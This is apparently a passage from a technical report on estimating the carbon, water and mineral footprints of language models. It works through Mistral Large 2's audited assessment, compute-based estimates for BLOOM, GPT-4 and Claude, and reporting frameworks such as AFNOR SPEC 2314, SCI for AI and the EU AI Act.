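6. Examine the denominator. A figure per request needs the length of the request and answer, and it should be a mean if anyone is going to multiply it by traffic. Multiplying it by the number of requests should never give more than the reported total.

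The boundary check comes first because a surprising result in a later check may only mean that two numbers cover different things. Passing one check doesn't show that an account is sound, since BLOOM's published total passes the second check despite its 7-tonne overlap. If an input is missing, the reader can try its lowest and highest plausible values. If the result barely changes, the input is not worth much effort.

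### Mistral's assessment of Large 2

In July 2025, the French company Mistral AI published a footprint for its Large 2 model in *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI*. The consultancy Carbone 4 carried out the assessment with support from ADEME, and two other consultancies, Resilio and Hubblo, reviewed it. According to Carbone 4's *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI*, no major generative AI company had previously released audited results for the full life cycle.

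The boundary is wide enough to include hardware manufacture and the electricity used by GPUs, CPUs and cooling. The result per response leaves out only the user's own device. Mistral introduces its total of 20,400 tonnes of CO2e as the footprint of "training" Large 2, but dates it to January 2025, "after 18 months of usage". The total probably includes both training and inference, since Carbone 4 says the assessment covers both.

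The 18 months are also hard to explain, because Mistral released Large 2 in July 2024 and people had been using it for about six months by January 2025. The period may include the model's development or the use of earlier models.

Outsiders can't do the next four checks. The announcement gives no GPU-hours, kilowatt-hours, idle power or hardware lifetime. It states that Mistral used location-based emissions but doesn't name the grid. If all of the 1.14 grams of CO2e per response came from electricity, the response would have used 2.9 Wh at 394 grams per kilowatt-hour, or 20 Wh at 57 grams. Without knowing the grid, readers can't tell how efficiently the service uses electricity.

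Bashir and colleagues, citing Mistral, put the embodied share at about 14.5%, which would be around 3,000 tonnes. That leaves about 17,400 tonnes for everything else, which is still not broken down into the final run, experiments and use.

The last check is more productive. If every gram of the total had come from use, the number of 400-token responses would be

*20.4 billion g ÷ 1.14 g = 17.9 billion*

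This is an upper limit, because training must have caused some of the emissions. Mistral also published totals and per-response figures for water and for mineral depletion, measured in antimony equivalent, and the same division gives lower limits:

| Impact | Total for Large 2 | One 400-token response | Maximum number of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases | 20,400 tonnes of CO2e | 1.14 g | 17.9 billion |
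| Water | 281,000 m³ | 45 mL | 6.2 billion |
| Mineral depletion | 660 kg | 0.16 mg | 4.1 billion |

The same responses caused all three impacts, so the lowest of the three limits applies, which is 4.1 billion responses. At 1.14 grams each, they would have emitted at most 4,700 tonnes, or 23% of Mistral's published total. The other 77% or more would have come from training and the rest of the model's development.

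This calculation assumes that 0.16 mg is a fair average for the whole period. The figure is for Mistral's chat assistant, Le Chat, and other customers may have used Large 2 with different hardware or batch sizes. The mineral data are also approximate, because Mistral says no reliable inventory of a GPU's materials existed. An error in the GPU's footprint matters less here, though, because it changes the total and the figure for a single response in roughly the same proportion.

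A response depletes about four times as many minerals per gram of CO2e as Large 2 does overall. This is likely because GPUs draw less power per hour when serving users than when training. Mistral may also have served the model on a cleaner grid than it used for training.

Mistral suggests three indicators for the industry: the absolute impact of training, the marginal impact of a response, and the share of inference in the life cycle total. It would make the first two mandatory and leave the third optional. However, readers can't work out the first from a total that combines training and use unless they also have the third. Companies may hesitate to publish the third because it would reveal how much traffic they get. If use made up 20% of Large 2's emissions, anyone could calculate that Mistral had served about 3.6 billion responses of that length.

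### From training compute to emissions

For a closed model, an outsider usually starts from training compute, the number of additions and multiplications that the chips carried out. A common approximation is six operations per parameter per token. Dividing by the speed of the chips gives the GPU-hours:

*GPU-hours = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × efficiency × 3,600)*

Efficiency is the share of the chip's peak speed that training achieves. The calculation then continues as usual, with power, overheads and carbon intensity.

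*LLMCarbon* was an early attempt, in 2023, to predict a model's carbon footprint before training starts. Its estimates were within 8.2% of the published operational emissions for five models. For GPT-3, the estimate was 554 tonnes, compared with the published 552, but the inputs included the number of chips, their average power, the data centre's overhead and the carbon intensity, all taken from earlier publications about the same run. The test shows that the equations work when such data are available, but it is weak evidence that they work for a model whose developer has published nothing.

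An estimated total can match a published figure even when one of its components is poorly estimated. *LLMCarbon* assigns 9.78 kg of CO2e to the manufacture of a V100 GPU, because it multiplies the processor's area by an emission factor and leaves out the card's memory, circuit board and heat sink. Its embodied total for a Meta language model was still within about 3% of the published 0.66 tonnes, mainly because it assigned 576 kg to the storage in each server. At the BLOOM study's 150 kg per GPU, the 512 GPUs alone would have contributed 0.86 tonnes.

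In a larger and more recent study, *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025) used Epoch AI's database of 897 notable models. For 131 of these, the database lists the training time and the number of chips, which they multiplied to get GPU-hours. For another 103, they used the formula above with an efficiency of about 27%, which they derived from models that had both kinds of data. The remaining 74% of models had too little information for either method.

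We can test the formula on BLOOM. Its 176 billion parameters and 366 billion training tokens imply 3.9 × 10²³ operations. An A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second in the number format that BLOOM used, so an efficiency of 27% gives 1.27 million GPU-hours. Training actually took 1.08 million, so the estimate is 18% too high. The error can be larger, because the five models in *LLMCarbon*'s test had efficiencies from 19.7% to 39%. Assuming 27% would make the estimate 27% too low for a model at 19.7% and 44% too high for one at 39%.

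### Estimates for BLOOM and GPT-4

Morand and colleagues estimate 220 tonnes of CO2e for BLOOM, compared with 50 to 80 tonnes in the two BLOOM papers. They call this one of their largest discrepancies and attribute it to their assumptions about where the model was trained and the electricity used there. Their method infers the training location from the developers' countries, which works badly for an international project that trained its model in France.

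Location may not explain the whole gap. Their estimate for GPT-4 implies 0.58 kWh of electricity and 58 grams of embodied emissions per GPU-hour. At those rates, BLOOM's hardware manufacture would come to 63 tonnes, more than the whole published footprint, and electricity at 57 grams per kilowatt-hour would add 36. Correcting the location would bring the estimate down to about 98 tonnes, still almost twice the published total.

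For GPT-4, Morand and colleagues start from 57 million A100-hours and average US electricity. They estimate 3,300 tonnes from hardware manufacture, 10,200 from the servers' electricity and 2,000 from cooling and other overheads, for a total of roughly 15,000. The electricity figure implies an average draw of 1.44 times the GPUs' rated power, which is plausible for a complete system.

The hardware entry of 58 grams per GPU-hour looks high, at more than five times the BLOOM study's 10.4 grams. One reason is that the higher figure is based on servers with four GPUs instead of eight, so each GPU accounts for twice as large a share of its host computer.

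They describe their 15,000 tonnes as very close to another estimate of 12,000 to 15,000 tonnes, but they acknowledge in a footnote that the other estimate covers only energy. The energy part of their own result is 12,200 tonnes, near the bottom of that range. Both calculations probably rely on the same unofficial reports about GPT-4's hardware and training time, so their agreement does little to confirm the true figure. Two independent estimates of the GPU-hours would be better evidence.

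The method is more useful for trends, where a constant error matters less. Energy use and emissions from training grew exponentially between 2013 and 2025, even as chips became more efficient. Emissions still rose in a simulation where the grid's carbon intensity fell by 25% a year from 2019, to 18% of its original level by 2025. Manufacturing accounted for a median of 23% of a model's estimated training footprint, with a range of 12% to 58%. The sample contains only models with enough public information, so the trend for closed models could be different.

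### When the compute estimate is too high

In December 2026, Anthropic gave outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates of its models' training compute. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year were trained with under 10²⁶ operations and that public estimates of their training compute were typically too high. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, the company clarified that the figure includes both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

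Anthropic had corrected outsiders before. Willison (2025) posted a note in March from a writer whom the company had told that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Such errors may come partly from inferring compute from a model's abilities. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan attributes much of the recent improvement to better algorithms, which make a model more capable without more computing.

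If an estimate of training compute is three times too high, the energy estimate is also three times too high, provided that the chips and efficiency stay the same. Efficiency depends partly on the number format, so an operation count without the format is a poor guide to electricity use. In a reply to backslashN, the forum user Vladimir Nesov had guessed that one group of Claude models took 3 × 10²⁶ operations in an 8-bit format. After the announcement, Nesov lowered the guess to less than a third as many operations, but in a 16-bit format, which runs more slowly on the same chip. The estimated hardware therefore only halved, from about 50,000 H100 GPUs to about 25,000.

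The announcement does allow a rough upper limit to be calculated. An H100 has a peak of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 27% efficiency, 10²⁶ operations take 104 million GPU-hours, and at 40% they take 70 million. Jean Zay's H100 partition recorded 0.9 kWh per GPU-hour, and at that rate the computation would use 63 to 94 GWh. The electricity would emit about 20,000 to 29,000 tonnes at the average carbon intensity of large US data centres, 313 grams per kilowatt-hour, but only 1,400 to 2,000 tonnes on the French grid of 2024.

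Anthropic may have used other chips, and in many cases it used considerably fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The ceiling also covers only the training behind a released model. Experiments could add several times as much, as they did for Olmo 3. A published estimate should give a range and name the input responsible for most of that range, which here is the location.

Another shortcut is to scale by model size, which Mistral says is roughly proportional to impact for the same number of generated tokens. Outsiders can seldom do this for closed models because developers rarely publish their parameter counts. The method also leaves out batching, hardware and the grid's carbon intensity, any of which can outweigh a difference in size.

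### Voluntary reporting rules

No common rule fixes the boundary of a language model's footprint. For physical goods, product category rules do this job. They specify which life cycle stages a manufacturer must include, so that declarations for similar products are comparable. Bashir and colleagues want such a rule for AI training but consider a complete one premature. In the meantime, they propose three tiers, based on what stands in the way of better reporting:

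| | Reportable now | Needs more data | Needs agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activities | Final training run | Experiments and data processing | Who reports the training of a shared base model |
| Power | Whole system during the final run, including idle power and cooling | Whole system during all activities | How to divide a shared cluster's power |
| Hardware | Public estimates | Data from the operator and its suppliers | A common method of calculation |
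| Grid | Annual average, location-based | Hourly figures | Average or marginal, location-based or market-based |

A developer at the first tier must also list what it omits and estimate the size of each omission. This is the most useful requirement because it would stop a figure for one run from being presented as the footprint of a project. ISO 14044 normally allows an omission only if it is small, typically under 1% of energy or mass, and experiments far exceed that.

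The tiers describe how much an account covers, but not whether a reader can check it. Mistral's assessment covers more of the life cycle than the first tier, but BLOOM's narrower account is much easier to recalculate. Bashir and colleagues also recommend publishing energy use alongside emissions, and note that no current standard requires both. If Mistral had published its energy use, readers could have worked out its carbon intensity.

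Mistral followed AFNOR SPEC 2314, a framework from the French standards body AFNOR. According to Greentech Innovation's *Digital ecological footprint*, more than a hundred people from companies, research, government and civil society helped to write it. AFNOR's *General framework for frugal AI* (2024) covers an AI system from its conception to its retirement, along with all the digital resources needed to deliver the service. It is meant for both suppliers and the customers who evaluate their statements. The full French text, AFNOR's *Référentiel général pour l'IA frugale*, has separate rules for communicating measured impacts and for calling a service "frugal". This distinction is sensible because a company can measure a service carefully without showing that anyone needs it. Mistral's case shows that following the framework doesn't guarantee that the public can reproduce the result.

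The industry group Green Software Foundation has extended its own method to AI. Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification* defines a score as

*SCI = (O + M) per R*

where O is operational emissions, M is embodied emissions and R is a unit such as a user, a request or a training run. Green Software Foundation's *Measure AI's Carbon Footprint with Purpose* lists the extension, SCI for AI, as ratified. It has two scores. The provider score covers development, training and the efficiency of deployment, while the consumer score covers the operation and monitoring of the model.

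Dividing the scores this way gives each party a number it can influence, but a customer who looks only at the consumer score does not see the emissions from training. Because each score is a rate, it can improve while total emissions rise. Bashir and colleagues add that the specification lets each user choose the boundary and the model's lifetime, so two companies can both comply and publish scores that cannot be compared.

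Access to data is another problem. Bashir and colleagues, who work for Amazon, say that cloud customers can already get the data for the first tier from their providers' dashboards. However, the Green Software Foundation describes an organisation that knew how much data passed through its system but could not measure its energy use because its software ran on someone else's hardware.

In December 2025, the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data centre hardware, and the German research institute Fraunhofer IZM announced work on a product category rule for data centre equipment. A finished rule would make manufacturers' figures for servers more comparable, but it would not specify whether a model's footprint includes failed runs or who reports the training of an open model.

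### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act goes further in that it is binding. Annex XI requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document the computing used for training, the training time and the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". A provider that doesn't know the energy consumption may estimate it from the computing resources used. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

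The Act does not require providers to report a carbon footprint. The annex does not mention hardware manufacture or water, and it does not specify whether "energy consumption" includes experiments, idle machines or cooling. One provider could therefore report only the electricity its GPUs used, while another reported the whole data centre's electricity under the same heading.

Providers must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request, but they don't have to publish it. The Act also exempts many open models from this duty, unless they are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. Regulators could therefore collect energy figures for closed models without customers or researchers ever seeing those figures. If regulators published even anonymised totals and stated clearly what they included, researchers could test methods like Morand and colleagues'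 on many more models.

### The case for disclosure and the reasons against it

Customers have the most practical need for the data. Desroches, Chauvin and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the sustainable scaling of AI dilemma*, argue that major providers' secrecy keeps companies from assessing the impacts of their AI use and meeting their net-zero targets. Mistral similarly argues that public institutions and users can't compare models without published figures. Mistral has a commercial interest here because it wants buyers to consider environmental performance, but this doesn't affect whether its argument is sound.

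Poor hardware data limited the Mistral assessment, so Carbone 4 asked Nvidia and other companies in the GPU supply chain for more transparency. Nvidia now publishes footprints for some of its boards, which has improved estimates for other models.

The main objection to publishing training compute is that rivals can use it to work out how much a model cost and how efficiently its developer works. In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the December announcement, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledges that publishing the figure puts the company at a competitive disadvantage, but considers the issue important enough to accept that. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, giving a similar reason for publishing the company's results on how well its models predict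 text.

Both companies released this information to support discussions about the safety of advanced AI, and neither disclosure included energy use. The disclosures show that a company can weigh competitive harm against other goals. Competitive harm is still a stronger objection for some data than for others. GPU-hours and chip types for an unreleased model could help a rival considerably, while a rounded electricity total for a model that has been on sale for a year would probably help much less.

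Some developers also want to hide where their data centres are. *From Cradle to Cloud* found papers that used the average US carbon intensity for this reason. This can make the estimate inaccurate, since some states have more than twice the carbon intensity of others. A developer could instead publish the actual carbon intensity, rounded to the nearest 50 grams, without naming the site.

The absence of a standard is a weaker reason to publish nothing. Morand and colleagues propose a table with eight entries for the final training run:

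- training time;
- type of GPU;
- number of GPUs;
- server model and configuration;
- type of data centre;
- how heavily the run used the hardware;
- data centre efficiency, such as PUE;
- country or state.

A developer knows most of these before training begins. To support all six checks, the table also needs lines for the measured electricity and the hardware's expected lifetime. It would still leave out experiments and use, but knowing the country alone would have kept Morand and colleagues from calculating BLOOM's emissions with the wrong country's electricity.
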